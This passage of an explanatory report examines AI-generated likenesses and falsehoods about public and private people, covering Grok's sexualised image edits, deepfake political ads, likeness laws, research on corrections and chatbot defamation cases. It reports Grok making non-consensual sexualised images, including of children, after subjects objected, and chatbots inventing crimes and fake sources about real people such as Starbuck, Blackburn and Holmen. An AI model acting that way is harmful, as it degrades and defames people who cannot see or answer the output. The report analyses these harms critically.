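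Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised differ because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% showed sexualised women, or about 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 and estimated 65%, or about 3 million images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Its count included men, children and people in swimwear. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 pictures in the sample, so it could be off by about a fifth in either direction from sampling error alone.

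Neither estimate shows how many people objected. The Center did not check whether people had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Musk, for example, clearly didn't mind the picture of himself.

Most of the people depicted in Grok's sexualised images were probably not famous. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them and public figures in 6%. The 6% is a share of all the images, not just the sexualised ones, and the researchers may have missed some minor celebrities. Even so, a filter that recognises celebrities would have stopped few of the sexualised images.

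On 8 January, X responded by limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users, and about a week later it announced its ban on revealing edits. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could also still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website.

Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Union opened an inquiry on 26 January, which the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes as examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks. The British media regulator had opened its own inquiry two weeks earlier, but MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains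 that British law limited that inquiry to how the images spread on X and excluded xAI itself.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the British case as still open on 14 October 2026. By then the regulator was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Grok had kept making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

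### The argument from consent

On 5 January a woman replied on X to a sexualised picture of herself, writing "Immediately delete this" and saying she had given no permission. She had much of what a good reply requires, since she had found the image and could answer on the platform where it appeared. But she wanted the picture deleted, not a mistake corrected. Anyone who had seen a user ask Grok for the picture already knew it was fake. In the formula for remaining believers, b was close to zero before she replied, and the harm remained.

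Supporters of equal protection start from consent. A film star hasn't agreed to a faked nude any more than a schoolteacher has. She may have accepted that critics will attack her films and that some people will lie about her, but she hasn't given anyone permission to make sexual pictures of her. People also don't need such pictures to judge her work, so the public interest that supports looser rules elsewhere doesn't apply.

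Consent can't govern everything a model produces about people. If a model needed a minister's permission to describe the minister's record, the minister could block any criticism. Hardly anyone thinks a cartoonist should ask a senator before drawing the senator's face. Sexual images are the clearest case for requiring consent, because people ordinarily decide who may see them undressed. For other likenesses, the lack of consent seems to matter mainly when viewers might also mistake the picture for a real one, and OpenAI's usage policies combine these two conditions.

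People who accept this argument may still disagree about images that nobody else sees. If harm depended only on what an audience believes, a sexual picture that a user makes and keeps in Grok's app would harm nobody. On the consent view, the user has already wronged the subject, even if she never finds out. The picture also differs from a private fantasy, which arguably wrongs nobody, because the file is easy to forward and a company produced it. A developer can refuse to make such images without settling the philosophical question, because users lose so little when it refuses.

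### The Take It Down Act

American law mostly treats public and private people alike when it comes to faked sexual images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 followed a case in which classmates of two high school students had used "nudify" tools on photographs from their social media profiles, as Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, recounts. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including a "digital forgery", meaning a fake that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image. For a fake of an adult, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) includes these conditions:

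- The subject did not consent to the publication.
- The subject had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm.

None of these conditions mentions fame. The definition of consent is also the same for everyone. It requires an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" (reprinted in Grand River Solutions' *Definitions — Take It Down Article*, 2025).

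Two of the conditions could still work against well-known people. A defendant might argue that an actress has already appeared nude in a film, or that a faked picture of a minister in bed with a lobbyist is a matter of public concern. The second argument is weak if the condition refers to the scene in the picture, which never happened, but stronger if it refers to the wider topic of ministers and lobbyists.

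A developer should not simply copy the Act. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it, and it punishes people for publishing images, not for making them. It also gives victims no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. Victims therefore depend largely on prosecutors and on the platforms, which must remove reported images within 48 hours, whereas a model can prevent the image from being made.

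### Why famous people might need more protection

The argument for stricter rules about famous people is mostly about harm to other people. If a fake video showed the head of a central bank announcing an emergency interest rate cut, investors might trade on it within minutes, and a denial an hour later wouldn't return the money they lost. A similar video of an accountant would mislead only the people who know her.

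The reach and consequences of fakes of famous people are better reasons for stricter rules than how easy the fakes are to make. Supporters also say that famous people are easier to fake, but this argument is getting weaker. Grok's users could start from a photograph, so they didn't need a model that already knew the person's face.

The 2026 midterm elections provide some evidence. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers had found 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that they had found 220 by 11 October, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the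 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million.

The Wesleyan researchers rely on news reports, disclaimers and what their own staff can spot, so their counts of AI ads are too low. The counts also include ads in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a handshake, so the number of deepfakes among them is far smaller. More than 70% of the videos found by October did not disclose the use of AI.

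Several of the ads depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate in Texas. In one, from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, an AI-generated Talarico recites social media posts he wrote years ago. The label "AI-generated" is in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The party's spokesperson defended the ad by saying Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words".

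Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an ad in which a lifelike Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, explains that it combined real remarks, some taken out of context and others reworded. This made the ad awkward to answer, because Talarico could truthfully deny giving the speech but had said some of it, and a careful explanation would repeat the remarks that Paxton wanted voters to hear. Talarico responded that the ad's makers were "lying about a candidate".

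None of this shows that the ads changed votes. The experts Walker interviewed mainly described their fears. Cailin O'Connor, who studies knowledge and belief at the University of California, Irvine, said that viewers who know a video is fake may still feel worse about the person in it. If so, labels will do less than lawmakers hope. Nate Persily of Stanford worried more that dishonest people will dismiss real recordings as fakes.

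These concerns support strict rules about fakes of candidates and central bankers, but they apply much less to film stars. A fake video of an actor praising a rival's film is unlikely to damage an election or a market. A developer who accepts the argument should therefore protect people whose apparent words lead others to act, some of whom, such as the chief executive of a mid-sized company, are not famous.

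### Realistic fakes, parody and written opinion

When someone writes that a candidate despises Christians, readers can consider who wrote it and why. But if a lifelike fake video shows the candidate saying so, the candidate seems to be the source, and viewers think they have judged the evidence for themselves. If the candidate denies it, viewers have to weigh the denial against what looks like a recording.

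The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about quotation marks in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which a psychoanalyst sued over quotations he said a journalist had invented. The Court noted that a quotation lets readers judge the speaker for themselves instead of relying on the author's description. It also held that deliberately changing a public figure's words is not actual malice unless the change materially alters their meaning. By that standard, an ad with fabricated footage of Talarico is easier to defend if it has him recite his old posts word for word than if it rewrites his remarks.

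A parody avoids the problem if viewers recognise it. Nobody was likely to believe the mock advertisement about Falwell, but a lifelike video of the same confession might have convinced some people. A label can help, but it may be lost when people share the video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and labelled it a parody. Musk then shared it on X without the label. It is safer to make the content itself unbelievable, because people can't remove that when they share it. Walker describes cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, that worked more like memes than deepfakes.

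Some videos are both absurd and misleading. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity. In it, a lifelike Talarico, wearing a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, sings about giving girls hormones until they grow moustaches. Few viewers will think he filmed this, but some may get a false idea of what he supports. A model asked for a video like this has to assess both whether viewers will think the scene happened and whether they will believe what it implies about the person.

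Strict rules about realistic fakes therefore conflict very little with looser rules about text. A model could write a savage essay about Talarico's theology and still refuse to generate a video of him preaching. The two rules overlap when text imitates a record, as in a fake transcript, a forged resignation letter or an invented quotation in a news story. A developer would do better to draw the line between commentary and false records than between words and pictures. The strict rule would then cover forged letters from a senator as well as deepfakes, and the looser rule would cover caricatures as well as opinion columns.

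### Likeness laws

Lawmakers' rules about likenesses generally protect everyone, not just celebrities. A Danish bill would require consent before anyone shares a realistic imitation of a person, and the protection would last for 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Because it would cover the dead, the protection would not depend on whether someone can answer back.

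According to the European Commission's Intellectual Property Helpdesk (2026), the bill exempts caricature, satire, parody and "criticism of power", but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. So a prime minister and a baker have the same right, but the exception will more often allow imitations of the prime minister. In June 2026 the Helpdesk still described the law as a proposal, due to take effect on 1 July. Cyprus had already created a similar right in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

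US senators from both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. The bill would give every person a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody. Musicians and actors have campaigned for the bill, and they would probably use the right most, as with OpenAI's opt-out for images.

American election rules depend more on the speaker's context than on consent. No federal rule covers AI in political ads, but more than 30 states had passed laws on it by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a label, and some ban certain fakes. Texas legislators considered a disclosure bill in 2025, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that voters in the state's primaries still saw many AI-made attacks.

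### The four requests as text and as video

The arguments for equal and stricter protection have little effect on the four test requests, because all four ask only for text. They matter much more if the user also wants realistic pictures, video or sound.

| Request | Text | Realistic image, video or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical monologue by a head of government | Write it | Offer a cartoon or an impossible setting instead of a lifelike confession |
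| Post accusing a councillor of bribery | Depends on the evidence, not on likeness | Refuse a picture of the councillor taking cash |
| Crime story with a named schoolteacher | Change the name | Refuse pictures based on the teacher's photograph |
| Summary of someone who went viral once | Write an accurate one | Refuse a re-creation that could pass for the original clip |

A developer who protects only famous people would block a fake video of the head of government but allow one of a town councillor, whom few people outside the town would recognise. That fake could decide a local election, and voters might have no local television station or newspaper to check it for them. Equal protection against false records handles this case better, and it doesn't require the model to recognise the councillor. The model only has to detect that the user has uploaded a photograph of a real person and wants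 to make that person appear to have committed a crime.

The teacher gains even more from an equal rule. A user who can't get a faked picture of a film star may easily find a teacher's photograph on the school's website. The person who went viral is in a similar position, because the old clip contains both their face and their voice. That makes them almost as easy to imitate as a celebrity, even if their fame has faded.

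Supporters of equal protection don't have to treat all satire equally. The consent argument applies to sexual images and to realistic fakes, though the fakes also risk deceiving people. A developer who accepts it can still let the model mock a head of government more harshly in writing than it mocks the user's neighbour.

### Do these rules protect the powerful?

Critics object that powerful people will use equal or stricter rules to suppress satire and scrutiny. Miers accepts that sexual images made without consent do serious harm, but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform that has 48 hours to act may remove a lawful image because that is easier than investigating the complaint. People with staff can also send many complaints. Before the Act passed, President Trump told Congress that he planned to use it himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online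 than he was.

The objection has little force against a ban on sexual deepfakes. A cartoonist who wants to humiliate a president has other ways to do it, and the Act's definition of a forgery excludes drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs. The objection is stronger against broad rules on political fakes. Kohls, who had made the Harris parody, sued over a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of it. The judge thought that the law would suppress satire as well as deception, and that counter-speech was a less restrictive remedy.

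An exception for satire would give everyone a reason to call their work satire. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by a Republican candidate for governor, alleging that it lacked the required label. The candidate replied that the ad was satire. An AI company's model would have to decide whether a request is satire, usually in seconds and without evidence from either side. If the rule instead depends on whether viewers could mistake the result for a real recording, the model doesn't have to make that decision. It can keep the joke and change the style, for instance by drawing the politician as a puppet.

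Some political value may still be lost. The ad in which Talarico appears to recite his own posts arguably gave voters true information, and a lifelike reading is more memorable than the same words in text. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own, but she was giving advice about winning, not arguing that a model should refuse. A developer could reasonably allow an obviously synthetic narrator to read verified quotations, with a label, which would keep the evidence without inventing a performance.

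Realistic fakes also weaken scrutiny. If voters have seen many convincing fakes, a politician who really was recorded taking a bribe can more easily claim that the recording is fake. One company's refusal to make fakes won't prevent this while other tools produce the same videos, but unrestricted use of fakes harms journalists and critics too.

Fakes do not mainly help weak people criticise powerful ones. Party committees and well-funded groups paid for much of the AI advertising in 2026. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the White House has released scores of AI-generated videos, some of them disparaging protesters. The president can answer a cartoon far more easily than a protester can answer one of those videos.

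## Whether a reply repairs the harm of AI-generated falsehoods

The arguments for looser rules about public figures and for measuring a person's ability to reply both depend on a reply being able to undo some of the damage a falsehood does. Psychologists have tested part of this assumption by telling people something false, correcting it and measuring what effect remains. The results are fairly encouraging when people see the correction. They are less useful for a chatbot's false answer, because the person it describes rarely gets a chance to correct it for whoever read it.

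### How well corrections work

*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard experiment. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. When researchers ask why the fire spread so quickly, many participants still mention the materials. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that the correction leaves the event unexplained, and people would rather keep a false cause than have none. Giving them another cause, such as arson, can remove the effect.

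Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, disagree about how well corrections work on average. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found a moderate effect on belief. Corrections worked less well for politics than for health, and less well for real falsehoods than for ones researchers had made up. Chan and Albarracín later pooled 75 studies of false claims about science and estimated a difference between groups of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11), where 0.2 already counts as small. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so corrections might have had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that finding in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) published a reply. This dispute is about scientific claims, so it settles little about whether corrections repair a person's reputation.

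Even a successful correction may wear off. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report that people update their beliefs very well at first but seldom keep the new belief, and they link the relapse to forgetting. A politician with a press office can repeat a denial every month, but a teacher who did the same would remind people of the accusation each time.

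### Corrections about people

A person's reputation depends on how others feel about them as well as what others believe about them. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction was immediate. According to Mickelberg and colleagues' summary of the design, participants read that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon, and then read that this was false. They still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the allegation did, but only if the candidate belonged to the opposing party.

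Thorson's earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this can happen. An accusation may leave a stronger feeling than its correction does. Or people may accept that the accusation was false but reason that a candidate who attracts one accusation has probably done something else wrong. This reasoning was more common when the accusation fitted people's politics, while the first effect occurred among supporters of both parties.

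Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tested the idea with mock social media posts. Each participant read about some fictional candidates whom nobody accused of anything, and others whom one post accused of misconduct and the next post cleared. In the first experiment, with 437 participants, the cleared candidates scored lower than the others by d = 0.56 straight away and by 0.27 about half an hour later. A second experiment with 517 participants gave 0.50 and 0.27. Among the 402 people whose ratings the researchers could analyse two days later, the effect was still 0.27. (Here d is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied between participants, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for science.)

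Participants were also less likely to pick a cleared candidate in a mock vote. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings, because they persisted when Cohen and colleagues counted only cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen.

Mickelberg and colleagues got better results for a man called John, who had no party or office. They ran three experiments with about 300 participants each. People read 27 mostly dull statements about John. One said, depending on the experiment, that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' tree. For some participants, a later statement retracted the claim. The retraction seemed to work completely for the affair and the tree, though the researchers could not rule out small lasting effects. For the dog, participants who saw no retraction rated John about 1.5 points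 lower on a seven-point likability scale than those who had never read the claim. Participants who saw the retraction rated him only 0.3 points lower, so it repaired about four-fifths of the damage.

John may have recovered better than the candidates because readers already had beliefs about politicians that fitted the accusation. Mickelberg and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept lowering people's opinion of a patient after a clear retraction, perhaps because it fitted existing prejudice. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose that people draw wider conclusions about the subject from a false claim and do not fully withdraw them after a correction. Someone who hears that a councillor took a bribe may decide that the councillor is greedy, and may still think so after a correction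 that dealt only with the bribe.

If this is right, it complicates the comparison in *Gertz*. A politician's denial reaches more people than a private person's, but it may repair less of the harm among those it reaches, particularly supporters of the other party. No experiment here compared the two kinds of denial directly, and a private person could face the same problem if the accusation matches a stereotype about their job, illness or ethnic group.

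The experiments also leave out much of what makes real replies difficult. Mickelberg and colleagues presented the retraction as a plain fact, whereas an accused person has an obvious motive to deny the accusation. The people described were fictional, so no participant had to decide whether to hire John or let him teach their children. None of these researchers tested a chatbot's invented claim about a real private person, followed weeks later by a denial.

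### Corrections from AI systems

AI systems can also correct people, sometimes with impressive results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against the theory. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers varied what the AI did.

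| What the AI did | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: argued with evidence over several turns | 10.9 |
| Experiment 1: did the same in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1: tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Experiment 2: argued with evidence over several turns | 14.6 |
| Experiment 2: sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Experiment 2: discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

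The difference between 10.9 and 13.8 could be chance, but the drop to 3.8 is too large for that. This suggests that a person answering a false claim will achieve much less with a bare "I didn't do it" than with documents and specific reasons. But when a chatbot invents an assault and gives no particular place or time, the accused person has hardly any details to disprove.

Even in the best result, much of the belief remained. In the second experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false. But participants already found these theories convincing, and people may more easily give up a stray claim about a stranger.

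*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested ways of correcting a chatbot's false claims. A chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, participants got a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points after Drew's correction, 3.0 after Dr. Kerry's and 2.6 after the web page's, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew had admitted the error, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups.

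The study's sample was too small to detect modest differences between the three methods, and it tested a mistake about spinach, which wouldn't turn people against anyone. Still, it suggests that a quick correction in the same conversation can work, whoever gives it. An ordinary person who is the subject of a falsehood can't arrange that, because they have no access to the conversation.

### Why fame helps so little with a chatbot's answers

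Everyone in these experiments saw the correction, so r, the share of believers a reply reaches in the earlier formula for remaining believers, was one. For a chatbot's false answer, r is usually close to zero, because even a film star doesn't know who asked. If a chatbot falsely tells a concert promoter that a singer assaulted a fan, and the promoter books someone else, the promoter has little reason to tell her.

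Famous people are more likely to eventually hear of an error about them. Suppose, hypothetically, that one reader in 10,000 tells the subject. If a chatbot gives 100,000 people a false answer about a celebrity, about ten of them will tell the celebrity. If it gives only 20 people a false answer about someone unknown, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that any of them will tell that person. The real chance may be higher, because people who ask about an unknown person often know them, but some of those people are employers and landlords, who seldom explain a rejection. Even a celebrity who learns of the error can't identify the other 99,990 readers, and a denial on television would miss many of them.

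It is also hard to know what to deny, because a chatbot may give different users different false accusations. A false newspaper story has one version, which its subject can answer point by point. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker with a large online following, is suing Google over 22 answers that he says its AI tools gave between August and October 2025. Adams (2026), the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists them. Four said that he had taken part in the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others said that he had been accused of raping a minor, that an ex-wife who does not exist had accused him of stalking, that he had falsely claimed military service and that he had shot a man in the leg.

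A public denial doesn't reliably stop a model from repeating a claim either. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had also said he was at the Capitol riot, and newspapers covered the suit widely. If his complaint against Google is accurate, Google's tools were making the same false claim that August.

A denial may help with later answers if the model searches the web before it replies. This may work well even for an unknown person if their name is unusual, since a single page about their real career could be most of what the search finds.

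### When a user publishes the text

An ordinary reply is much more likely to help when a user publishes what the model wrote, such as by posting the bribery accusation on a town forum with open comments. Every reader sees the same words, so the councillor can respond to the actual allegation. The experiments on corrections are a reasonable guide here, and they suggest that the reply would help a good deal but not fully restore the councillor's reputation.

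Readers can now also ask an AI system whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) examined about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In an accompanying experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that Grok had written the fact-check, their reactions split by political party.

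Such a check could help or harm someone in the councillor's position. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Most requests were about politics, economics and current events, where there are plenty of sources to check. There may be far fewer about a town councillor, so a chatbot checking an accusation against one may find only the accusation itself.

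### Getting the company to act

A person who can't reach the people who read the falsehood can still complain to the AI company. Well-known people who did this have got attention very quickly, though the response was not quite a correction.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing in autumn 2025 about false claims from the company's Gemma model. She then found that the model also produced a false story about her. According to a letter her office published, Gemma's answer to "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" was that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign, and it included links to nonexistent news articles. She actually ran in 1998, and there was no such accusation.

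Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within hours of the letter's publication, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, which quotes Ars Technica. Few schoolteachers could get that response from Google. But Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* notes that developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. Google said it had never meant the model for factual questions from consumers. Because Gemma is an open model, people can also download it and run it on their own computers, and Google can't correct those copies. Three weeks later, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office complained in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the company had still not responded meaningfully.

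Starbuck learned of Meta's false claim only because a motorcycle dealership hostile to him posted a screenshot of the chatbot's private answer on X in 2024. After he sued, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly and admitted that an earlier fix had not solved the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025 on terms that hardly any private person could expect, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

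He had less success with Google. By his account, he complained on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 answers in his lawsuit is dated 14 August.

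Starbuck filed the $15 million suit that October. In PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson says the claims mostly concerned Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023, which doesn't fit the dates of those 22 answers. Google also argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them produce false statements, and that he could not name "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

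Together, those two arguments would leave most subjects with no case. Subjects who can't see other people's conversations with the chatbot have to question it themselves to find out what it says about them, and the company can then reply that they provoked the answer and were its only readers.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She held that Starbuck did not have to name the readers at this stage. He had described two people who approached him about claims they had got from Google's AI. One of them seemed to believe that Starbuck had been at the Capitol. He also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a chatbot he called a habitual liar. The judge replied that the figure was at least possible, which is all Delaware requires of a complaint. The figure may well be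 another false statement, because chatbots don't normally have access to such records.

The judge also let the claim of actual malice proceed, since both sides accepted for now that Starbuck is a public figure. His letters mattered because they might show that the responsible people at Google knew about the false statements and did nothing. Complaining to a company can therefore help a subject in court even if the company corrects nothing. But Starbuck will have to prove what was in the letters, who read them and what those people believed. The judge did not consider Google's warnings to users, because she had no evidence of their content or who saw them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the ruling as based on ordinary defamation precedents, leaving the new questions about AI for later.

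Less prominent people have had a harder time. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, lost his case against OpenAI, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a child murderer, relied on a privacy group to complain for him. The comparison is rough because nobody publishes the complaints that companies quietly resolve or ignore. Still, it suggests that fame helps people reach a company's executives more than it helps them reach a chatbot's readers.

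### Correction channels for everyone

Most chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer, but only the user who received the answer can press it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives more protection to the person the answer is about. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Anyone, famous or not, can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them, without having to prove fault or damage. The organisation normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and the person can complain to a regulator for free.

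These rights work well for a database, where a clerk can change the wrong entry, but a language model has no such entry. Its false claim that an accountant went to prison may appear nowhere in its training data, because the model composed it while answering. If the model copied the claim from a web page, the company can stop it from using that page. Otherwise the company can retrain the model, add an instruction or filter the output, but the claim could still return in other words.

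OpenAI has told people that they may ask it to correct false statements about them, but that it may not always be able to. It has offered to remove a person's information from ChatGPT's answers instead. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

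Regulators have not fully settled what the law requires. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people have rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that some models may contain personal data and others may not. Its task force on ChatGPT had already concluded that warning users about errors does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

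Blocking a chatbot from writing a person's name is a crude but fairly dependable remedy. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, both of whom it had falsely accused. A block also suppresses true statements and affects everyone with the same name. That might suit a schoolteacher who would rather a chatbot said nothing about them. But blocking a mayor's name would prevent residents from asking about the mayor's record, so a company should be slower to offer a block to people in office.

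A narrower fix is harder to verify. If a company asks its model about the accountant 300 times in different ways and never sees the false conviction, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of tests. That is probably good enough if 20 people ask about the accountant, but if 100,000 people ask about a senator, the same rate could mean 1,000 more false answers. Companies therefore need to test fixes for famous people more thoroughly, because more people ask about them.

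None of these remedies reaches people who have already read the falsehood. Only the company can reach them, and only if it still has the conversations. It could search them for the false claim and have the chatbot tell the affected users that it had made a mistake. *Tornillo* might prevent an American government from ordering this, but a company could choose to do it. The person the claim was about would never need to learn who had asked. Sen and Lee's results suggest that users would think better of a chatbot that admitted its mistake, at least within a single session. The search would intrude on users' privacy and miss deleted conversations, and a late notice might remind some people of an accusation they had forgotten. Notifying users makes most sense for serious claims, such as an invented crime, and for recent answers that someone may be about to act on.

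## What happens to private and semi-public people

To get a company or a court to deal with a falsehood, a person needs to know about it and have money and patience. Private people often lack all three. Semi-public people have an additional problem, because journalists and websites have written just enough about them for a model to make confident claims. The direct evidence is a handful of legal cases about chatbot answers and search summaries. Older research on accusations and online abuse shows how such claims can affect people, though none of it involved AI.

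### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen is a private person. noyb (2025), in its complaint to Norway's data protection authority, called him a "regular person" who had never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story had the correct home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. A neighbour who checked those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

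No one has shown that anyone but Holmen read the answer. He feared what would happen if other people saw it, telling the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". noyb said the answer could be reproduced from other accounts but published no evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that its staff tried five chatbots and got the story from none of them. It adds that, without the full conversation, nobody can rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts influenced the answer. The case is good evidence that a model can invent a terrible crime for an unknown person, but not that the invention damaged Holmen's reputation.

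Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. It would have made little sense for him to deny the murder around Trondheim, because nobody there had heard of it. Once he went to the press, his name became known in many countries, though always alongside the correction. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's access to web search, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Going to the press worked partly because his case was shocking enough to make the news.

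In the complaint it filed for him, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model and tell everyone who received the output about any restriction on his data. noyb had argued that Norway should decide the case because OpenAI's Irish office mainly did sales, but by June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge. noyb still lists the case as pending 20 months after filing.

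### Brian Hood

Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire, a rural district northwest of Melbourne. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he had served time in prison for bribery (ThePrint, *Australian mayor readies world's 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content*). He learned of it from members of the public, and nobody knows how many people had seen similar answers. The bribery scandal was real and involved Securency, a banknote company part-owned by Australia's central bank, but Hood was the whistleblower (University of Technology Sydney, 2024).

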